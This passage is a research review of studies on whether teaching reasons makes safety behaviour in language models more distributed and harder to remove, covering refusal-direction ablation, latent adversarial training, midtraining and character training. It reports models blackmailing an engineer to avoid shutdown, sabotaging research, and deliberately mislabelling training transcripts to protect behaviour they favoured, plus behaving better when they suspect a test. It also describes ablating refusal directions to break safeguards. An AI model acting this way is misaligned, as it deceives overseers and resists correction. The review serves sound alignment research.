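Dropping the refusal from the training examples made the model far more willing to answer harmless requests but slightly less safe on this test. On four sets of harder or disguised harmful requests, training on reasons alone was about as safe as training on refusals with reasons. The models complied with an average of 20% and 21% of these requests, respectively. All these models learned by imitation, so the form of the examples can produce or prevent a shortcut even when the type of loss stays the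 same.

Dropping the stock refusal gained 32 percentage points, but adding the polite opening to the reasons removed 27 of them, even though that opening refuses nothing. The model seems to easily link any fixed opening to alarming words. Reasons may help largely because they begin differently each time, although the further gain from naming the requested action suggests that their content matters too.

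Kim and Kim also measured which words in a request most affected the first token of the answer. The model trained on reasons alone responded mainly to words that carried the request's meaning for 78 of 79 harmless XSTest requests. The model trained on both refusals and reasons did so for only 7, and usually responded to a risky-sounding word. Kim and Kim describe the first model's sensitivity as more distributed, meaning distributed across the words of the request. This is evidence that the model is better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, but it doesn't show whether refusal depends on more layers, heads or neurons.

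### Does training with internal noise spread refusal out?

"Distributed" is equally ambiguous in work on latent adversarial training (LAT). At each step, LAT finds a small change to one layer's activations that makes the model perform as badly as possible, then adjusts the weights so that the model answers well despite the change. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) expected such changes to spread refusal over more directions. They compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with one copy trained with LAT and another trained with similar changes to its token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer.

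For each model, they subtracted the activations on 100 harmless requests from those on 100 harmful ones and used singular value decomposition to find the main patterns in the differences. They also deleted each model's own refusal direction and counted the refusals that remained.

| Model | Variation in first pattern | Variation in second pattern | Refusals left after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
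| Original chat model | 49% | 5% | 20% |
| Embedding disturbances | 44% | 5% | 38% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 17% |

Abbas and colleagues describe the LAT model's refusals as more concentrated, because the first two patterns account for 74% of the variation, compared with 54% or less in the other models. The refusals could equally be called more distributed, because the second pattern matters much more than in the other models. The figures describe directions in the activations at one point in the network, not how many parts of the network produce a refusal. Deletion worked best at layer 14 in all three models, so LAT does not seem to have moved refusal to other layers.

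The model with the least concentrated differences also kept the most refusals after deletion, which fits the idea that a concentrated behaviour is easier to remove. But the comparison covers only three models, and the confidence intervals for the LAT model and the original model overlap. Deleting one direction removed more than half of the refusals even in the most resistant model.

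## Whether teaching reasons changes conduct in unfamiliar situations

The comparisons above mostly use harmful requests similar to those in the models' safety training. Millière's argument is about unfamiliar situations, where a model that has only learned dispositions should go wrong more often than one that weighs reasons. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether training on reasons improves conduct in such situations. Most found that it does, but the models they compared usually differed in other ways too.

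### Good conduct with and without an explanation

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic staged dilemmas in which a model could protect itself or its goals by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, attributes this mainly to a gap in the safety training. That training consisted almost entirely of chats, whereas in the dilemmas the model acted on its own through tools such as email.

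Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4 through further training. The model had misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three dilemmas (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). They generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas and kept only those in which the model behaved well. For a second dataset, they generated the answers with added instructions, such as to acknowledge uncertainty and act openly, and removed those instructions before training. The model behaved well in both datasets, but it wrote more about its values and obligations in the second.

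In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. For example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to do more without human approval.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct with fuller reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
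| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | not stated | 19% |

The final rewrite mattered most. In this step, Claude reread each answer alongside the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have, and rewrote the answer to fit. Leaving out the step that improved the users' questions raised misconduct only to 2%.

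The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated test of misbehaviour, while training on similar dilemmas had not improved results on such tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same weakness. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those used to test it, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

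The "reasons" in this study are explanations that the user sees. Anthropic switched off the model's hidden reasoning in all these datasets. After the advice training, the model wrote out its options in the blackmail dilemma, rejected the unethical ones and accepted being shut down. This looks like evaluative reasoning, but Kutasov and colleagues did not alter or remove the written reasons to see whether the decision changed. They also report no measurements of the model's internal activity.

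### Reasons or better answers?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but they accept that the quality of the answers also matters a great deal. The second and third datasets may have contained better answers, which could explain some of the difference. The number of examples does not explain it, because they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and got similar results.

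However, their design does not separate the effect of reasons from the effect of answer quality. The added instructions could also have made the answers more open or more deferential to people, and the final rewrite could have changed the advice itself. The plain transcripts also contained some reasons. In one, the model declines to sabotage a competitor because doing so would compromise its integrity. A cleaner test would keep each decision and remove only the reasons for it.

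de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, came closer to such a test with small models. They trained Qwen3-4B to put its final answers to mathematics problems in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training example began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. But a neutral sentence about the question belonging to a larger set of problems raised it to 62.5%, which is 62% of the gain. Other neutral sentences helped less, and de la Fuente and Conmy cannot explain why any of them helped. Without that control, one would have credited the whole gain to the stated policy.

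They also trained a model to give weight to animal suffering. One set of training answers explained the advice by its effect on animals, and another gave the same advice for ordinary practical reasons. Training on the first set produced more concern for animals on new questions. This favours the view that the content of the reasons matters, but the test scored how much concern an answer expressed. A model trained to write about animal suffering would score well even if it gave the same advice as a model trained on the second set.

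Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* adapted Anthropic's approach to Gemini 3 Flash. Training on chats that displayed the desired traits improved results on all four tests of unfamiliar situations, which included role-played conversations with a deluded client and tasks that pressured the model to break rules. Replacing SFT with a variant of DPO sometimes gave slightly better results, though not consistently, so preference optimisation did not generalise worse than imitation here. The team also found that models pick up accidental patterns from carefully written data. For example, a model trained on sensible requests for clarification asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?".

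### Explaining the rules before showing examples

Many reasons could usually explain the same few examples of good conduct. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to control which reasons a model learns by adding a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its specification, which describes how it should behave and why.

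An experiment with cheese preferences demonstrated the effect. Researchers trained two copies of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents about different specifications. One specification explained the preferences by affordability, and the other by attachment to American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats expressing the preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable options in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Because the chats were the same, the documents must have caused the difference in generalisation.

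Li and colleagues then tested the method on staged dilemmas like Anthropic's. The specification included an explanation of how fear of being replaced can distort judgement. The fine-tuning data contained only single-turn conversations, whereas in the test the model handled a company's email and came across evidence that it might be replaced.

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
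|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The method in the second row uses only the supervised fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, and its results depend on the amount of data. When Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning set to up to 80,000 examples, fine-tuning with written reasoning caught up in Qwen3-32B, and both methods brought misconduct close to zero. The documents may therefore mainly reduce the number of examples a model needs, although the test can't show any remaining difference when both scores are nearly perfect.

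They also compared three specifications built on the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third matched the second's length but added more detailed rules instead. Both longer versions reduced misconduct, but explanations were better than extra rules at preventing models from reinterpreting their own safety rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with extra rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. This is some of the better evidence for teaching reasons, because understanding a rule's purpose should help with this kind of failure in particular.

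### A changed expectation of how AIs behave

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that training on reasons may also change how the model predicts an AI character will behave, and that this could partly explain their results. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on predictions learned in pretraining, partly from science fiction about dangerous AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if its safety training were tied to one character.

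To change what models expect of AIs, Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories did not involve blackmail, but they still reduced misconduct. A larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Because the stories often narrate a character's reasons, these results don't show whether the reasons or the changed expectations made the difference. Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough. If so, the model could be copying how AIs behave in the stories without weighing any reasons.

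A negative result from March 2026 makes this explanation less certain. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three versions of a model similar to o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing the aligned action, one on the same number about AIs choosing the misaligned action, and one on neither set. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks using SFT and reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

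On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. On most of the chat tests, the two models trained on the documents scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment more prominent, however the AIs in them behaved. On the blackmail test, however, the model trained on documents about good AIs did better. OpenAI's and Anthropic's results can both be right, because Anthropic used different documents and added training on good conduct afterwards.

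### Recognising a test

A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. In Anthropic's original 2025 study, *Agentic misalignment*, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested and more when it stated that the situation was real. OpenAI says its own experiment did not control for this possible explanation.

Kutasov and colleagues point out that the models they trained had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so the models could not have memorized them. But a model can still detect that a situation looks contrived, and training on thousands of similar dilemmas could easily teach it to do so. This objection applies less to the advice data because its conversations look nothing like the test, though training on ethical problems may still make a staged one easier to detect.

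New scenarios are a better test of how far the improvement extends. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) nevertheless reports new kinds of misconduct in later models. In one experiment, a model had to label transcripts by whether another AI had followed its instructions. In every transcript, the other AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The prompt said that developers would use transcripts with that label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%.

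When the prompt was changed so that developers would discourage whatever was labelled "compliant", the error rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The transcripts were the same, so the stated consequences influenced the labels. In that respect these models come closer to evaluative reasoning than anything in the training studies, but their sensitivity to consequences led them to mislabel data to protect behaviour they approved of. Giving them an option to decline reduced wrong labels to 4.4% and 16.7%.

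The rates don't measure how often such misconduct happens in ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. They also caution that a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Still, a perfect score on the blackmail test did not guarantee good conduct in every unfamiliar situation.

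### Keeping a character when told to drop it

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) uses "depth" in another sense. It calls a trait deep if the trait has replaced the model's default behaviour, so that the model keeps it when told to stop playing a role. In this report's terms, the paper measures persistence under adversarial prompting.

The researchers gave each of three models, with 4 to 8 billion weights, 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones. For each character, they wrote about ten first-person statements. In the distillation stage, a larger model answered prompts in character, and the researchers used DPO to train the smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers used SFT to train it on the results.

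To test how deep a trained character went, Maiya and colleagues told the models in eight different ways to stop playing a character, then used a classifier to identify the character from the answers. Models given only a prompt describing the character often went back to sounding like ordinary assistants. Adding a direction to the activations worked well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Distillation was more reliable on average, and adding the self-reflection stage improved it further.

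In a second test, the original model answered a question in its normal style, the user asked to hear more, and the trained model replied. The table shows the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and self-reflection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

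Self-reflection seems to help, but the models that received it were also trained on 12,000 more in-character examples. Maiya and colleagues did not compare them with models given the same number of ordinary in-character answers. The distillation stage, which uses preference optimisation, already produced traits that held up better than prompted ones.

The test also measures how a model speaks more than what it does. When a user asked where to buy steroids, Llama refused in several different characters, changing only its tone. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used character training to change decisions. The models that learned to avoid risk still avoided it when the choice was presented differently. But on tests with other stakes and resources, character training did not consistently beat training directly on a benchmark of such choices.

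Whether a model defends a belief when challenged is also a poor guide to how much has changed inside it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to take on historical characters such as Darwin. They used a linear probe to measure how true outdated beliefs appeared in the model's activations, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also challenged the model to see whether it would defend those beliefs. For comparison, they included a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful data from one narrow area makes a model misbehave in many others.

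| Training | Shift towards "true" | Claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

Open Character Training made the model defend its claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, but the internal shift measured by the probe was less than half as large. The comparison is rough because the misaligned model was tested on different statements. The probe may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds in context.

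### From wide generalisation to depth

Wide generalisation does not show that training has changed the network deeply. If conduct improves in ten kinds of dilemma, training may have strengthened one feature that the model uses in all ten, or it may have made ten separate changes. The behavioural scores would be the same, but deleting the shared feature would undo the whole improvement, while deleting one of the separate changes would undo a tenth of it.

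Training Claude only on advice to users also changed what it did as an agent, so the two kinds of behaviour must depend on some of the same parts of the network. Those shared parts could be a single direction or thousands of neurons in every layer. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that training on traits also generalised widely, and they suggest that persistent traits of the assistant character may carry good behaviour from one domain to another.

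There is direct evidence that a small shared structure can be enough to spread bad behaviour to unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical text presented as the words of either a reckless or a careful speaker, and recorded how its activations differed. Nadaf summarised the difference in each of four unrelated subjects with four directions out of 5,120, and these overlapped heavily between subjects. After training on narrowly harmful data, 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When Nadaf deleted the shared directions from the activations throughout training, none were, while deleting random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the model without the harmful training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

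The deletion also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have blocked more than the spread. Three kinds of edit to the trained weights failed to eliminate the misalignment afterwards, even though it depended on few directions. Good conduct taught through reasons might work the same way, but nobody has run the equivalent experiment on Claude or on the models trained by Li and colleagues.

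The training method can also determine whether a broad feature is involved. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), using LoRA to train Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code moved its activations towards a misaligned character and made it misbehave widely. Training all the weights on the same data had neither effect.

Evidence that the new behaviour generalises also doesn't show how hard it is to remove. Kutasov and colleagues gave several versions of a smaller Claude model further reinforcement learning, and the versions that began better aligned than the others remained so. But that training targeted harmlessness, so it encouraged the behaviour it might otherwise have removed.

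de la Fuente and Conmy ran a harder test on two public versions of Qwen3-32B from the midtraining study. Both had learned from answers with written reasoning, but only one had first read documents about the specification. The researchers then trained both on ordinary instructions, using answers that Qwen itself had written. At its worst point, the version without the documents had lost 88% of its improvement on the dilemmas, compared with 39% for the version with them. If the original training had cut misconduct from 50% to zero, for example, these losses would bring it back to 44% and about 20%.

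Written reasoning in the fine-tuning data was therefore not enough to make good conduct last. Training on the documents seems to have helped, though each result comes from a single training run. The study also had no comparison model trained on an equal amount of text that stated the rules without explaining them, so good conduct may have lasted longer because of the additional training rather than the reasons.

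## Values taught during pretraining, and what survives when refusals are removed

In the midtraining study, the model was trained on text about its specification only after ordinary pretraining. If values added that late form a thin layer over what a model learned from the web, teaching them throughout pretraining might make them harder to remove. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) tested this by adding moral commentary to the pretraining text.

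### Moral commentary in the training text

The researchers started with 500 billion tokens of ordinary text. They used a classifier to find the harmful documents and added a random sample of benign ones of equal total length. The two sets made up about 10% of all documents. For each document in them, a language model with access to a 35-article constitution wrote a short first-person reflection, as if it had paused partway through reading. The reflections comment on the values at stake and cite relevant articles. They average 53 tokens, so they make up only about 0.55% of the training text.

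A special token before each reflection marks a change of speaker, and the same token later marks the assistant's turns in conversation. The model is meant to learn a character with known values during pretraining, so that later training only has to make the assistant speak as that character.

Minder and colleagues trained five versions of a model with 3 billion weights:

- one on the text without reflections;
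- one that also skipped learning from the harmful documents;
- one with reflections throughout pretraining (the "early" version);
- one with reflections only in the final stage of pretraining (the "late" version);
- one with reflections throughout and again in the final stage.

The early and late versions learned from the same tokens in a different order. All five versions then went through identical supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, with answers written to match the character. The study didn't use preference optimisation, so it can't show whether that method's effects are shallower than those of other methods.

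### Three measures of alignment

The first test has 678 questions about everyday decisions, each with four options, only one of which complies with the constitution. In one question, the organiser of a composting scheme wants more households to join. The compliant option is to share data on the scheme's benefits, and one of the other options is to shame households that haven't joined. The model doesn't see the constitution, and guessing would score 25%. A harder subset contains 217 questions that a small reference model usually got wrong.

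The second test uses AIRiskDilemmas, a public set of two-choice dilemmas that the training did not target. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The score is the share of dilemmas in which the model prefers a risky option, such as deception or seeking power. The researchers audited the labels that mark options as risky and judged only 42.8% clearly correct. They kept only the dilemmas with correct labels, but the models ranked in the same order on the full set.

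In both tests, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the fixed options, because small models often hedge or refuse when asked to write an answer. For the third measure, resistance to harmful requests, the models wrote answers to eight sets of direct and disguised requests. For most sets, the researchers counted an attack as successful if any of five answers was harmful.

The early version chose the option that complied with the constitution 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the version without reflections. The table shows the early version's advantage in percentage points on the two harder tests, at this scale and in a smaller run.

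| Test | Compared with | 1.7 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion weights, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | No reflections | about 2 | about 18 |
| Dilemmas | Late version | about 4 | about 19 |
| Hard constitution questions | No reflections | about 6 | about 18 |
| Hard constitution questions | Late version | about 7 | about 14 |

Late teaching barely improved either value measure in the larger model, but it made the model more resistant to harmful requests than early teaching did. Early teaching did not improve choices in dilemmas about accepting human correction, where the version without reflections was the least misaligned.

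Minder and colleagues conclude that the advantage of early teaching grows with scale. But they tested only two scales, and the larger run used both a bigger model and more text. Their confidence intervals also leave out variation between training runs.

The advantage appeared mostly after SFT. At the end of pretraining, the early version scored 52.1% on the constitution questions and the version without reflections scored 49.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. On dilemmas, the gap was 2.8 points before SFT and 18.2 after it. The prompts differed between the two stages, so the absolute scores aren't comparable. The gain on dilemmas also depended on the form of the SFT answers, and was mostly absent when the researchers used the original answers to the same requests.

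Early teaching therefore seems to have made the later training more effective, though on its own it changed the model's choices little. This resembles a possibility raised by Lazar's view, that a small later change connects the model's behaviour to something it has already learned. In another test, the researchers ran SFT without any examples that cited a particular article. The early version still cited that article 21% as often as it did after the full training, so it had kept something from pretraining.

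### What survived when refusals failed

Minder and colleagues then deleted each trained model's refusal direction (directional ablation) and, in a separate test, replaced the special markers in the chat template with ordinary speaker labels. Both interventions broke refusals in every version, while general ability changed by at most three points. Changing the template barely affected the value scores. Ablation lowered them, but the two versions with reflections from the start still scored higher than the others. The researchers infer that values "sit deeper than refusals".

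The experiment shows that these choices depend less on the refusal direction than refusals do, but it doesn't show that values are deeper than refusals. The result is some of the better evidence that safety behaviour has separable parts, and that counting refusals can miss the parts other than refusal.

Choosing between two options doesn't require a refusal, so there was little reason to expect the refusal direction to control the choice. A matching test would find a direction that separates aligned choices from misaligned ones, remove it and measure both behaviours. If the value scores fell sharply and refusals remained, we would conclude by the same reasoning that refusals sit deeper. The value scores of the other versions also barely changed under the new template, so that stability wasn't specific to early teaching.

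The two kinds of score also differ in how easily they change. If a model has a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer each time it responds to a request, the chance of at least one harmful answer in five is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. If an intervention raises the chance per answer to 10%, this attack success rate rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. When the model chooses between fixed options, an intervention can reduce the probability of the aligned option from 90% to 60% without changing the score, because that option is still the most likely. Refusals could therefore look fragile and values robust even if the intervention had weakened both by similar amounts.

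A model can also keep its lead over another after refusals are removed even if its score drops more. For example, a model that falls from 67% to 60% loses seven points but stays ahead of one that falls from 55% to 51%, which loses four. Measuring how well each model's values survived requires comparing these losses, preferably as a share of each model's advantage over guessing.

The models with reflections lost the most resistance to harmful requests under both interventions, partly because they started with more. Minder and colleagues suggest that stronger alignment may also give a model a sharper internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests, which an intervention can exploit. They describe the same vulnerability in a preliminary report on *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, where the 1.7-billion-weight model with early reflections was the most susceptible to ablation. They suggest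 there that the method concentrates safety in one easily found direction. If so, reflections that explain what is wrong with a text concentrated refusal in fewer directions, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

### Ablating other models with safety in their pretraining

In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about safety taught in pretraining. They used models from *Safety Pretraining*, a project that filtered harmful web text, rewrote some of it as safer narratives and added examples of refusals. Some of the models also learned from text with tags marking harmful content. All had 1.7 billion weights, so they differed mainly in their training data.

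Agnihotri and colleagues tested six of these models and four other open models, each before and after deleting a direction from its activations. They gave each of the resulting 20 systems 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, and a language model judged whether the answers were refusals. On a sample of ten requests, its judgements correlated at about 0.98 with those of human annotators.

| Pretraining data | Effect of the deletion on refusals of harmful requests |
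|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | Refusals fell |
| Safe text only | Refusals fell |
| Safe text and rewritten harmful text | Many refusals became answers |
| The same, with harmfulness tags | Small change |
| The same, with refusal examples but no tags | Smaller effect than without the examples |
| The same, with both tags and refusal examples | Smallest change |

Safety behaviour held up best when training combined several kinds of safety data. Agnihotri and colleagues attribute this to safety signals spreading across the model's representations, but they didn't measure that spread. They also conclude that training only on refusals is easy to undo, but none of the six models they list had refusal examples as its only safety data.

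The method as the paper describes it has a more serious problem. The researchers first subtracted the average harmful activation from the harmful activations, and the average harmless activation from the harmless ones. They then took the direction of greatest remaining variation as the refusal direction. But the subtraction removes the difference between the two groups' averages, so in the earlier example of two clouds of points, this method would pick the horizontal axis and miss the gap between the clouds.

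A model could therefore pass the test because the deletion missed its refusal direction. This might explain why Qwen3 lost no refusals. The deletion did weaken refusals in several other models, so it evidently removed something refusal depended on. But a small effect is weak evidence that refusal is widely distributed. Minder and colleagues used the difference between the two averages, which targets refusal more directly, and their models with pretrained values did badly. Agnihotri and colleagues also measured only refusals, so their results can't show whether other values survived.

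### Continued training on chemistry

Minder and colleagues also trained all five versions further on 60,000 educational chemistry examples. The attack success rate on one set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early teaching gave no clear protection. When they mixed in 3,000 safety examples from the original SFT data, the rate was about 2% in every version.

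The value scores also fell in every version, but the versions trained with reflections from the start still scored higher than the others. The safety examples reversed most of these drops too. The chemistry result is better evidence of persistence than the ablation result, because the chemistry training didn't specifically target refusals.

Chemistry training also changed how the models answered, so it is hard to say how much their values weakened. In the early version, the total probability of the four answer letters fell from 0.60 to 0.14, as the model became more likely to begin a sentence instead. It scored 40.1% on the constitution questions with the usual prompt, but about 55% to 57% when the researchers supplied the beginning of a sentence announcing a choice. Most of the apparent loss came from the form of the answer. The attack success rates may include a similar change in form,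 since the models had to produce their refusals without such help.

### Timing or reasons?

The early and late versions were trained on the same reflections, so comparing them tests the effect of timing. It can't show that reasons made the values persist, because both versions were trained on the same reasons. The early version differs from the version without reflections in several ways at once, since it was trained on moral judgements, reasons for them and text in the voice of its future character.

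Experiments on the smaller model separate these a little. Each changed one feature of the reflections:

- Third-person reflections had the same substance and citations as the first-person ones, but the resulting model did little better on the constitution questions than one without any reflections.
- Short summaries of the documents also brought little improvement on those questions, so extra well-written text was not enough.
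- First-person reasons for refusing improved choices in the dilemmas, but gave worse results than the standard reflections on the constitution questions and on harmful requests.

The third-person reflections worked less well than the first-person ones, so the voice evidently mattered and reasons were not sufficient by themselves. The model may have learned how its own character thinks, much as the stories in Anthropic's work may have changed how models expect an AI to behave. The summaries failed, which suggests that moral content mattered too, but moral content includes verdicts as well as reasons. No version kept the first-person verdicts without the reasons for them, so these results don't show whether the reasons mattered.

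The reflections contain some reasoning. In a discussion of the preliminary report, one of the researchers said they had tried to make the generator explain why things were wrong, in at most 128 tokens. But they instructed it to write only one short sentence on benign text, so many reflections contain no reasoning.

The small scale also limits these experiments. The main versions scored 26% to 37% on the constitution questions, where guessing gives 25%, and hardly differed from one another on the dilemmas. We therefore can't tell which feature of the reflections produced the bigger model's large gain on dilemmas.

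The value tests also don't show whether a model weighs reasons. The researchers inferred the model's preference from the probabilities it gave the options, before it had written anything. It might have weighed the considerations internally, or learned to favour options that sound honest or fair. Millière would count that learned tendency as another set of dispositions, however early the model had acquired them.

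### When to begin

Studies of refusals and harmful answers give less support to introducing safety data as early as possible. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, using the methods from the *Safety Pretraining* project. They introduced the safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%, and gave another model only safe text throughout.

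With ordinary sampling, models that started safety training after 20% or 60% of pretraining were generally the safest, both before and after instruction training. After further training on harmless mathematics problems, starting at about 20% worked best. Starting from the beginning worked best with a search method that drops continuations when the model predicts that a harmfulness tag will come next. An early start also made it easier for linear probes to separate safe text from harmful text, but this clearer internal distinction did not guarantee safer answers under ordinary sampling.

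Sam and colleagues suggest that safety training may need existing general knowledge to build on, and that starting too early might produce shallow rules of thumb. They did not test this explanation. Starting earlier also meant more safety data, but the models with the most safety data were not consistently the safest, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the results.

Minder and colleagues cite Sam and colleagues' work as showing that earlier safety interventions make models more robust, which is a stronger claim than that work supports. The two studies' results agree quite well when we compare the same behaviour. For harmful requests under ordinary sampling, starting late worked at least as well as starting early in both studies. The clear advantage of starting early was in Minder and colleagues' value tests, which Sam and colleagues did not use.

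Later training seems to be able to either weaken or bring out what a model learned in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding documents about AIs behaving well to the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened this effect but did not remove it. In the models Minder and colleagues trained, by contrast, most of the advantage on the value tests appeared only after SFT. The two results don't conflict, because the tests and documents differ.

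Safety training added after pretraining can also last. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), models that had received safety training between pretraining and SFT stayed safe when the researchers reduced the share of safety data in SFT, while models without that stage became less safe. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that small amounts of conflicting data in later training could override the motivation that midtraining had taught, although most of the experiments used one simple setting. The two results are compatible, because removing examples that support a behaviour is a milder test than adding examples that contradict it.

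## How to test whether reasoned behaviour is more widely spread and harder to remove

To test the hypothesis, researchers need to vary preferences and reasons separately, and to measure in the same models both how widely the behaviour is spread and how hard it is to remove. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how hard it is to remove, and Hu and colleagues measured only behaviour. Researchers could do all of this in an experiment on small open models.

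### The models to train

All the models would start from one base model and train on the same harmful requests, harmless requests on the same topics, and dilemmas with two options. They would all first learn to imitate good answers. Half would then continue with SFT, while the other half would switch to DPO on the same requests, with a rejected answer added to each. DPO suits this test better than ORPO because ORPO's loss consists mostly of imitation. The rejected answers should match the preferred ones in length and style, since otherwise a model could learn to tell them apart without learning anything about safety.

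Within each half, some models learn from answers that give reasons before the decision. The others learn from the same decisions and replies, but neutral text of equal length, such as a restatement of the request, replaces the reasons. This gives four combinations: imitation only, preferences, reasons, and preferences with reasons.

*Why2Speak* (2026) shows why the neutral text is needed. It studied models that decide whether to intervene, and found that cutting their written reasoning short changed many of the decisions. Much of that effect came from disturbing the format. When the study compared the reasoning with neutral filler text instead, the content of the reasoning had a measurable but modest influence.

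The pretraining arm could use the models from Minder and colleagues, who have released their code, data and checkpoints. Their 3-billion-parameter version without moral reflections could serve as the base model for the four combinations. The versions with early and late reflections would get the imitation-only training. All example answers would have to fit the character in the reflections, since early teaching otherwise brought little benefit.

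This arm tests only the effect of when a model learns its values. To test the effect of reasons in pretraining, researchers would have to pretrain two more models, one on first-person verdicts with reasons and one on the same verdicts with neutral text instead.

Matching the models' starting behaviour is difficult because models with similar refusal rates can have very different log-odds of refusal. Suppose one model refuses a request with a probability of 99% and another with 99.99%. A test would score both as nearly perfect, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2. An intervention that lowers the log-odds by 6 makes the first model answer 80% of the time and the second only 4%. The second model's refusal mechanism would seem sturdier, even though the model only started with a larger margin.

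Equal training will probably not produce equal margins, so researchers should compare the models twice, once after the same number of examples and once at saved checkpoints where the log-odds are equal. If the two comparisons disagree, the difference may come from the strength of the behaviour rather than the kind of training. Each combination also needs several training runs, given how much the random seed affected Cao and colleagues' results.

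### Measuring spread

Activation patching gives each part of the network an effect, e, which is how far patching that part moves the log-odds of the decision. The participation ratio turns these effects into a single number:

participation ratio = (Σ |e|)² / Σ e²

The ratio estimates how many parts contribute substantially to refusal. Ten equal effects give a ratio of 10, whatever their size. If one effect is 0.91 and nine are 0.01, they add up to 1 and their squares add up to 0.829, so the ratio is 1²/0.829, or about 1.2. Taking absolute values stops parts that suppress refusal from cancelling out parts that support it.

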